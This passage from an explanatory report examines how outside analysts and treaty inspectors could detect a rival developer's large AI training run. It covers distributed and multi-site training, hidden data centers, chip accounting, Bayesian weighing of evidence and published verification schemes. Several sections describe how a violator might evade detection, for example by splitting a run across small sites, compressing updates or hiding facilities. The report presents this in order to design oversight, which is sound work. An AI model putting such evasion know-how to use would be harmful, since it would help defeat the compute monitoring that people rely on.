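| Experiments, synthetic data and other research | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The first row covers only models that OpenAI released or announced. If the company had finished a huge run and shelved the model, the cost would be in the second row, among the experiments. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so their figures for the last quarter of that year were forecasts.

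Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, also spend most of their research computing budgets on work other than final training runs. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used the companies' stock market filings to estimate that final runs took 22.6% of research computing costs at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because they keep chips busier than experiments do.

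A developer's spending on research computing can rise sharply without its next model needing a larger training run. OpenAI's spending grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Yet Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out several months earlier. OpenAI had found that extra RL on a smaller model gave better results for the money. Epoch expected GPT-6 to reverse the drop, but OpenAI does not appear to have published a figure that would test that prediction.

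A run of a given size also becomes harder to notice as the developer's fleet grows. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s. The upper figure was about a quarter of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2024, but 6% a year later. Epoch writes that a lab with a million H100 equivalents could do dozens of GPT-4-sized runs at once. Such a company can start another run just by reassigning chips.

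Satellite images can still help identify where such a run might be. Ordinary pretraining needs fast links between chips, so the candidates are usually a developer's few largest sites. Epoch's estimate for GPT-4.5, for example, drew on images of a Microsoft data center in Goodyear, Arizona. But it only narrowed the run's length to between 90 and 165 days, whereas job records would show when the run started and ended.

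A company that moves many chips from serving customers to a training run might tighten its usage limits or rent more capacity. Either change is weak evidence of a run, because a surge in customer demand would have the same effects.

### Why distance makes training difficult

A run can use several sites if they can exchange data quickly enough. In ordinary pretraining, the chips have to pool their corrections before each new cycle, and a full set of corrections has one number for each of the model's weights. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that for DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, each exchange would take about eight days over home internet connections with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second. V3 needed about 235,000 cycles, so the run would take 5,000 years.

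DiLoCo, a method that Google researchers published in 2023, makes the exchanges less frequent. Each site trains its own copy of the model alone for up to 500 cycles. The sites then pool their changes and continue from the same new version. This cuts the traffic up to 500-fold with a small loss of quality, which grows with the number of sites. Going from one site to eight is like losing a third of the training compute, and Epoch's rough extrapolation suggests that a run across 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as an ordinary run.

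Developers can also compress each exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe a model with 72 billion weights that independent participants trained over ordinary internet connections in return for rewards. Their software divided most of the changes into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sent only the 64 largest in each block. Each of these took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, compared with 32 bits for an uncompressed number, so the saving was

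$$\frac{4{,}096 \times 32}{64 \times (2 + 12)} \approx 146.$$

The participants exchanged changes only once every 30 cycles, and altogether they sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. Covenant-72B still scored about as well on standard tests as Meta's Llama 2 70B, an older model of similar size trained in the usual way.

RL is even easier to spread out, because the chips that generate attempts can use a version of the model that is a few updates old, and they send back mostly text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 RL run combined more than 800 separate machines or small clusters, and generating attempts took four times as much computing as the training itself. Most of the chips in such a run would be doing inference, which makes the run hard to recognize from power data.

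### Several large sites

An AI company can avoid much of the communication problem by laying its own fiber-optic cables. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run, which would use far more power than any single site has today. The run would use 4,800 km of cable to connect 23 data centers in the eastern United States, each beside a gas plant with about 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. In 100 days it would reach 5×10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest run known at the time.

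Epoch assumed a model with 72 trillion weights and a cycle of about five seconds. The sites would pool their corrections in every cycle, as in ordinary training, with 16 bits for each weight. Light takes 0.024 seconds to travel the length of the cable. With a connection of 6 petabits (6×10^15 bits) per second between neighboring sites, each exchange would take

$$\frac{72 \times 10^{12} \times 16}{6 \times 10^{15}} + 0.024 \approx 0.22 \text{ seconds}.$$

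Even if the chips did nothing else during the exchanges, the run would take at most five days longer. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers. Epoch argues that such a run is feasible, though it doubts that these particular plants could supply so much power. It expects companies to prefer single large sites as long as they can get enough electricity, because a run across many sites is harder to manage and more prone to faults.

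Companies have already split training runs in more limited ways. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several data center buildings, which Epoch thinks were close together. Epoch estimates that the run used 5×10^25 to 5×10^26 FLOP, and the upper figure would make it about as large as Grok 4's. Nvidia tested training a model with 340 billion weights across two sites 1,000 km apart. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) reports that Google trained a model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. Developers rarely publish where they trained a model, so there may have been larger split runs.

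Spreading a run over a few large sites does little to hide it. Each site in Epoch's example would need at least 300 MW, and satellite images reveal data centers of that size fairly reliably. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports Heim and Pilz's argument that only about a dozen companies own enough data center capacity for the largest runs, even across several locations. A government could track those companies' chip purchases wherever the chips went. New cables are also evidence. Microsoft alone had signed fiber contracts worth more than $10 billion by early 2025, according to the head of the research firm SemiAnalysis.

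The evidence from cables is weaker now than when that article appeared. Google's training run across four regions needed only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which existing connections between data centers can often provide. In a simulation of eight sites, Google's new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary training. The method can also combine different generations of chips, so a developer could use older hardware that would slow down an ordinary run. Google has published these results only for fairly small models. If the method works as well for the largest ones, a developer could train across its existing sites without any visible construction.

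An analyst should estimate the largest possible run from a developer's whole fleet as well as from its biggest site. The provider's job records would be the best evidence of what the computers were doing. Network records could also help, because sites that exchange model updates for weeks have a different traffic pattern from sites that answer customers' questions.

### Many small sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) separates runs across a large company's own clusters from community runs, in which many participants contribute chips over the internet. Community runs are still tiny by comparison. Covenant-72B was the largest so far when its developers announced it in March 2026. It learned from 1.1 trillion tokens, so its total was about

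$$6 \times (72 \times 10^{9}) \times (1.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.8 \times 10^{23} \text{ FLOP},$$

or a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. About 20 participants with eight Nvidia B200 chips each did the training, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449*. The blockchain company BlockEden.xyz, in *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), describes plans for a much larger model on the same network, but no results appear to have been published.

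Epoch found that the compute used in community runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for the largest runs overall. If both trends continued, community runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen, because organizers would need an enormous number of chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project to date, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Community runs are currently easy to observe because they recruit participants openly. Covenant-72B also coordinated its participants through a public blockchain.

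A company secretly breaking an agreement would be a more serious problem. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that as long as large runs are legal, they will probably take place in a few large data centers. A ban would give a violator a reason to spread its run over many sites, perhaps with only 5,000 chips each. Inspectors might then have to monitor fairly small data centers too.

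Spreading the chips across small sites would not make buying them any less conspicuous, however. Epoch has projected that the largest run could use 2.5 million H100e by late 2027. A developer could fit these into 23 sites with 90 MW of IT power each, just small enough to fall in the range that Epoch finds harder to detect. But it would need nearly a million GB200 chips and, at Epoch's typical costs, almost $80 billion. Purchases on that scale would be hard to miss in the accounts of the chip maker and the buyer. A developer that rented the capacity from several providers would leave records with each, and the providers could combine those records to catch compute structuring.

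Scher and Thiergart also discuss limiting the connections between groups of chips. Each group of perhaps 128 chips would have fast internal links but only a slow connection to everything else. That connection could carry text to and from customers but not the corrections from an ordinary training run. An inspector could check the cables without seeing any code. Better compression will make such a limit harder to set, because training will need to send less data between groups.

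### Undeclared data centers

Even perfect monitoring of every known data center could not rule out a run in an unknown one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centers as a separate task that needs different evidence from checking declared ones.

A site for a large run is hard to hide because of its size. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 of the chips need about 130 MW before cooling, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. By one estimate, only about 500 data centers worldwide exceeded 10 MW in 2023. Ten teams each visiting one site a week could have inspected them all in a year. There are more now, but still few enough for a serious inspection program if governments allow the visits. The difficulty is finding sites that aren't on the inspectors' list.

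Policy analysts have considered existing industrial buildings, underground sites and military bases as places to hide a data center. Using an existing factory avoids the land clearing that usually reveals a data center, and the electricity use may not stand out, since some aluminum smelters draw more than a gigawatt. But Colossus 1, also a converted factory, needed new substations and dozens of gas turbines, which outsiders photographed. A thermal image might also show a heat pattern that doesn't fit the factory's supposed business.

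An underground site would hide the building and much of its equipment, but 130 MW of heat would still have to leave through air or water at the surface. Excavation is also slow and visible. A military base could keep its power supply out of public records and keep visitors away, though foreign intelligence agencies already watch such bases. A government could use any of these options more easily than a private company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, which would have to hide billions of dollars of spending from its auditors and investors.

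Heim and Pilz argue that the cost, the shortage of suitable sites and the scarcity of chips make large secret data centers unlikely. Large projects are also hard to keep secret because they involve thousands of builders, electricians and suppliers. If each of 5,000 people independently had a one-in-a-thousand chance of revealing the project in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be 1 − 0.999^5,000, or more than 99%. With 200 people, it would be 18%. These figures are too high if most of the workers believe they are building an ordinary data center, or if they fear prison. Baker and colleagues likewise warn that the value of whistleblowers and interviews depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are.

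They nevertheless rely mainly on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies to find hidden sites, with satellite images as a supplement. When Western governments revealed Iran's underground uranium enrichment plant at Fordow in 2009, American officials said they had known about it for years. A private laboratory might have to wait just as long to hear about a hidden data center.

Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips than search for secret buildings, because few companies make advanced chips and a large run needs many of them. If inspectors could account for nearly every chip, they could put an upper bound on the computing power a hidden site might contain. The smuggling cases show that present records are not good enough for this.

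### Progress that needs less compute

Researchers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with fewer operations. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI estimated from about a decade of language models that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every eight months (plausible range 5 to 14), which is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). Amodei guessed in early 2025 that the gain was about fourfold a year. Both figures predate the faster improvement in OpenAI's pretraining scores in 2026.

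Suppose a model takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. That would occupy about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40% utilization, and their servers would draw about 41 MW. The table shows what an equally good model would need two years later.

| Yearly gain | Compute needed (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days | Power for the servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 3.1×10^25 | 10,000 | 13 MW |
| 2.8-fold | 1.3×10^25 | 4,100 | 5 MW |
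| 5.3-fold | 3.6×10^24 | 1,200 | 1.5 MW |

Newer chips would reduce the power further. The smallest of these runs would also take little space, as a current example shows. Marin, an open research project begun at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion weights in August 2026. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives its planned total as 2.7×10^24 FLOP over about three months, on 11 racks of Nvidia GB200s. Those racks hold 792 chips, draw about 1.5 MW, and would fit in a corner of an ordinary data center. Outsiders know about the run because the project publishes its progress live. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), pretraining was due to finish on December 1.

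Advances in RL can suddenly lower the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. Epoch estimates that the methods behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, let developers match a model's performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of later training matches one that previously took $200 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of later training. The estimated saving varies between tests, rests on limited data, and excludes the cost of the experiments needed to develop the methods.

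Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws based on pretraining compute would lose their effect if progress came from other methods. He cited reports that developers were disappointed with their latest large pretraining runs. OpenAI's 2026 results suggest that pretraining can still produce substantial gains, so he may have expected its decline too soon. His warning about the laws still holds, because a developer can combine pretraining with RL and stay below a limit that counts only one of them.

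Better training methods do not necessarily make the most advanced runs smaller. A developer trying to stay ahead can use both better methods and more compute, and Epoch expects training compute to resume its growth for this reason. Chip records and satellite images should therefore remain useful to a laboratory worried about a rival's next advance. They are much less useful for preventing anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, since the runs needed to reach it keep getting smaller.

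Companies that are behind can also save compute by learning from the leaders' models. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Counting chips would not have revealed this, but Anthropic found evidence of it in how its service was used. Tests of a released model might also reveal this kind of training.

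Negotiators could respond by lowering an agreement's compute limit every year. After two years at the slowest rate in the table, the limit would correspond to a 13 MW site, and inspectors would have to consider most of the world's 500 or more large data centers. At the fastest rate, they would also have to look for a few racks in much smaller data centers.

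## Combining the evidence into a judgement

None of the signals described so far can settle by itself whether a rival has started a run of a given size, so an analyst has to combine them and state how likely such a run is. It is tempting to count the suspicious signals, but many of them would look the same without a run. The analyst should instead ask how much more likely each piece of evidence would be with a run than without one. This ratio is its likelihood ratio. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, uses it as follows:

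$$\text{odds after} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{run})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no run})}$$

Odds are the probability of a run divided by the probability of no run, so a probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19.

Kimpson and colleagues simulated a power meter that detected at least 96% of runs from a five-minute reading, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An alarm therefore has a likelihood ratio of at least 96. An analyst who had put the chance of a run at 5% would raise it to 83% after one alarm, or lower it to about 0.2% if there was no alarm.

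The 1% false-alarm rate comes from a comparison with simulated inference. If the real site sometimes does other work with a regular rhythm, and the meter raises an alarm in 10% of cases without a run, the likelihood ratio falls to 9.6 and the same alarm implies only a 34% probability of a run. The "no run" case has to include everything else the rival might plausibly be doing, including work that an agreement allows.

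### Counting each source once

An analyst can multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent. Suppose a newspaper, a public database and a consultant all report that a rival is expanding a site, and that each report seems three times as likely if the rival is preparing a run as if it is not. Multiplying the three ratios gives 27, which would raise a probability of 10% to 75%. But if all three relied on the same air permit, the analyst has one piece of evidence, and the probability should rise only to 25%.

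The same applies to measurements. If two independent estimates of a site's power are each accurate to within a factor of 1.4, their average is accurate to within a factor of about 1.27. Averaging doesn't improve accuracy if both estimates come from the same permit.

It helps to trace every figure to its source and note what that source can prove. For example, State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 as deployed, notes that the figure comes from an Elon Musk post, not a filing, and keeps another 440,000 separate because he had only announced them. It doesn't list the site's tenants separately, which avoids counting the same chips twice.

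Repeated readings from one instrument can also share an error. A batch job that causes a false alarm at noon will probably cause another at 12:05.

### Matching chips with sites

Sales and rental records give one count of a developer's chips, and known data centers give another. The two should agree once the analyst allows for chips that are not running:

$$\text{remainder} = (\text{owned} + \text{rented} - \text{rented out}) - (\text{at known sites} + \text{awaiting installation} + \text{retired})$$

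Suppose a rival can use 1.2 million H100e, of which 1 million are at known sites and 100,000 are awaiting installation. The remaining 100,000 are the ones to look for, since they would be enough for a very large run. They may also not exist. If the counts of 1.2 million and 1 million could each be wrong by 10%, the likely error in the remainder is

$$\sqrt{120{,}000^2 + 100{,}000^2} \approx 156{,}000,$$

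which is more than the remainder itself. With counts accurate to 1%, as a good chip register might provide, the error would be about 16,000, and 100,000 missing chips would demand an explanation.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) does a similar calculation for the whole world, using Epoch AI's data. It traces 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted in H100 equivalents) to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.1 million are in China and 3.4 million belong to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these, leaving roughly a million, which they treat as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. However, a 10% error in the world total would be about 2 million chips, twice that limit.

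Chips' locations are harder to find than their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten attribute only 15% of the chips to known sites. Epoch's later figure of 46% covers more sites and excludes chips that are not yet running. The AI Futures Project is much more optimistic about what governments could do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, it estimates that the US and China could together track down 98.5% of existing chips. That would still leave 300,000 of 20 million chips unaccounted for.

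An analyst should first check ordinary explanations for any unexplained remainder. A chip maker may have booked a sale months before the chips were running, or the developer may have rented some chips to another company. Smuggling records may help account for chips in China, though Epoch AI's estimates leave out computing that Chinese customers rent abroad. If none of this explains the remainder, the most likely places to look are small sites near the developer's known suppliers and operators.

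### A rival with 1.4 gigawatts

Consider a hypothetical rival with 1.4 GW of facilities and about 1.2 million H100e, much like Anthropic at the end of 2025. It has promised not to start a run of 5×10^26 FLOP or more, which is Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4. At 30% utilization for 90 days, all its chips together could perform

$$(1.2 \times 10^{6}) \times (1.979 \times 10^{15}) \times 0.3 \times (7.776 \times 10^{6}) \approx 5.5 \times 10^{27} \text{ FLOP}.$$

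The upper limit assumes the H100's 8-bit speed because that is the fastest format the rival is likely to use. The 16-bit speed used in earlier examples would halve the total. The forbidden run needs about 9% of the 8-bit total, or 108,000 H100e.

Epoch's estimates of a site's power are usually within a factor of 1.4, so the analyst should repeat the calculation with 1.4 times fewer and 1.4 times more chips:

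| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100e | 860,000 | 1,200,000 | 1,680,000 |
| Most FLOP in 90 days | 4.0×10^27 | 5.5×10^27 | 7.8×10^27 |
| Share needed for 5×10^26 FLOP | 13% | 9% | 6% |

The error hardly affects the answer, because the run would fit easily even if the rival had only the lowest number of chips in the table. Better images would not change that.

Outside evidence can still exclude a run about 26 times the size of Grok 4's, but not one of the same size. With the largest number of chips in the table and 50% utilization, the rival would reach about 1.3×10^28 FLOP in 90 days. A larger run in that time is unlikely, though not impossible, since the true number of chips could lie outside the table's range. Capacity alone could exclude a run the size of Grok 4's only if the rival had fewer than about 65,000 H100e, which is too few for a serious rival.

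### Adding an attestation and an audit

To estimate the chance that the rival has broken its promise, the analyst needs a starting probability. A company that does one 90-day training run a year is in the middle of one about 25% of the time. The promise should probably lower this figure, but a suspicious competitor might ignore the promise. The likelihoods below are invented to show the method.

| Evidence | Chance of seeing it with a run | Chance without a run | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a run afterwards |
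|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | | | | 25% |
| Thermal images show busy sites | 99% | 97% | 1.02 | 25% |
| Rival tightens customers' usage limits | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 34% |
| Cloud provider attests that there is no such run | 15% | 95% | 0.16 | 7% |
| Audited allocation report also shows none | 5% | 90% | 0.06 | 0.4% |

The thermal images barely change the probability of a run because the sites would be busy anyway. The attestation changes it much more. The 15% chance of getting that attestation despite a run allows for a provider that mistakes the run for other work, knows only about its own data centers, or lies. If that chance were 40%, the probability of a run after the attestation would be 18% instead of 7%.

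The last row assumes that the auditor has its own evidence, such as job records taken directly from the developer's machines. If the auditor built the report from the provider's logs, it would probably repeat the provider's mistakes. If it missed half of the runs that the provider had missed, the ratio would be 0.56 and the final probability 4%, ten times the probability in the last row. An audited report of the VCAD kind is therefore most valuable when the auditor does not rely on the provider's logs.

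The result also depends on the starting estimate. If the estimate for a competitor began at 50%, it would still be 19% after the attestation, and 1.3% after the independent audit. Two laboratories with different starting estimates could agree on every likelihood and still disagree about whether an attestation was enough, so they should agree on the required evidence before the delay begins.

A missing attestation is harder to interpret. With the numbers in the table, it would raise the probability from 34% to 90%, because an honest developer almost always gets its attestation. But if 30% of honest developers refused to protect their trade secrets, the probability would rise only to 59%. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could define a refusal to cooperate as a violation of its procedures, and note that nuclear non-proliferation inspectors can presume the worst from a refusal.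 Such a rule would discourage refusals only if the agreement said in advance exactly what each party must show.

### False alarms between rivals

A false alarm could end a slowdown that everyone was honoring. If one laboratory wrongly concludes that another is cheating and resumes its own training, the other will see the resumption and have a real reason to resume too. Suppose that being cheated would cost a laboratory one unit, and wrongly ending the mutual delay would cost it four. Ending the delay makes sense only if the probability *p* of cheating satisfies

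$$p \times 1 > (1 - p) \times 4,$$

or *p* > 80%. Asking a question costs far less, so it is worth doing at 34% and perhaps at 10%. An analyst should set separate thresholds for asking, for requesting a visit and for abandoning the agreement.

A verifier can accept missing some violations in return for fewer false alarms. The online essay *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that the parties to an agreement would want any cheating to stay secret, and uses a model from cryptography in which deterrence depends on the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught. If a secret run would gain a company $1 billion and exposure would cost it $5 billion, a detection chance above 20% should deter it. Deterrence works less well against a company that expects the run to make it unbeatable.

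Kimpson and colleagues combine meter readings in a way that limits false alarms however long monitoring lasts. They compare each reading with 5,000 simulated readings from sites without the training run. A reading scores 1/(2√*p*), where *p* is roughly the share of simulated readings that look at least as suspicious. An ordinary reading scores about 0.7, and one more suspicious than all 5,000 scores about 35. The test multiplies the scores and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, so two top-scoring readings in a row would trigger it.

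The drawback is that a long quiet period makes the product extremely small. After a month of ordinary readings, even an unbroken series of the highest scores would take about 39 hours to trigger an alarm. Restarting the calculation every day avoids this, but at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per site per day, 50 monitored sites would produce about 18 false alarms a year, each of which somebody has to resolve.

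The first step should be to ask the developer privately about the specific site and dates, and to request an answer that an auditor can check. "We were running a batch of evaluations" is a better answer if the auditor can find the batch in the job records. Further satellite images help when the doubt is about an undeclared building, a delivery or a new power supply, but they will not establish what a known, busy site is computing.

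If doubts remain, an agreed visit can settle them. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two precedents. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for "challenge inspections", which a member can request at short notice when it suspects a violation. The New START treaty gave the United States and Russia 18 inspections a year for specific tasks such as counting warheads. A fixed annual number seems the better model for laboratories, because a request would not amount to an accusation and a competitor could not disrupt research with endless visits. The visits would have to take place within days, because a 90-day run may already be several weeks old by the time it raises suspicion.

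### Four published schemes

Several groups have proposed ways of combining evidence so that one method covers another's gaps, mostly for governments to use. The most restrictive proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22.

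| Scheme | Structure | Role of physical signals | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil and colleagues | Ten methods in three classes | Images, heat and energy use reveal large sites | Tracking and reporting by the chips need more research |
| Baker and colleagues | Six largely independent layers | Sensors near the chips form one layer; satellite images are a supplement | Developers have yet to build or stress-test much of the technology |
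| Scher and Thiergart | Locate the chips, then account for their use | Less reliable than tracking chips | Most methods need years of development |
| Scher and colleagues | Strict limits, with nearly all AI chips in monitored sites | One of many ways to find existing chips | Nobody has tried such a system, and governments lack the political will |

Wasil and colleagues sort their methods by the access they need. A country can use five of them on its own: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers, and two depend on changes to the chips. Wasil and colleagues are most optimistic about physical signals. They call infrared images particularly promising for finding concealed data centers and expect a site's energy use to give a reasonable estimate of its FLOP. The A100 measurements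 described earlier suggest that they are too optimistic about energy use.

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power. The other three are whistleblower programs, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think any one layer could verify compliance if governments implemented it fully, but that the technical layers can probably be circumvented until research advances.

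The remaining three layers depend on people. If each independently had a 30% chance of missing a violation, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But whistleblower programs and interviews rely on the same employees, and a small, loyal team could defeat both. In the worst case, the three layers always fail together, and the chance of missing a violation is still 30%.

Scher and Thiergart's approach fits the hypothetical rival best. A data center would keep a register of its chips' work and let a verifier check it, to show that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. A run of 5×10^26 FLOP at 50% utilization would need about 5% of the rival's chip-hours over 90 days, so the verifier would have to account for at least 95% of them. Inspectors could count chips and install cameras now, but rerunning some of the declared work would require a data center that both sides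 trust. The Institute for Progress still wants the US government to arrange a fully verifiable data center.

MIRI's draft treaty would ban keeping the equivalent of more than 16 H100 chips together outside a monitored facility. At 40% utilization and 16-bit precision, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. They fit in two servers that draw about 20 kilowatts, so satellites could not detect violations of this limit. To find small clusters, the treaty would rely on chip records, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and inspections.

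Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight schemes, including these four, and concluded that finding hidden chips receives too little attention and is the first task to become impossible as the limits fall. They judge that sites with 10,000 H100e are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them. This threshold rests largely on one satellite-image classifier, which recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Finding a data center is harder than recognizing one, so the practical threshold is probably higher, as Epoch's trouble with sites below 100 MW suggests. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out a deliberately hidden site with up to 100,000 H100e, which is almost enough for the hypothetical rival's forbidden run.

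Companies could adopt parts of these schemes by contract. They could let a shared auditor count chips, install cameras and power meters, check job registers and interview staff, and they could open a whistleblower channel to that auditor. They could also buy satellite images together. But they could not inspect chip factories, demand customs records or search for a hidden site in another country. An agreement that included a Chinese laboratory would probably need both governments.

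Scher and Thiergart designed their schemes to catch a well-funded government that could silence its own citizens. Two American laboratories monitoring each other have an easier problem. A company hiding a run would have to deceive its auditor, cloud providers and investors, as well as employees who could leave for a competitor. Simpler checks may be enough for this case, which Scher and Thiergart list among the subjects that still need study.
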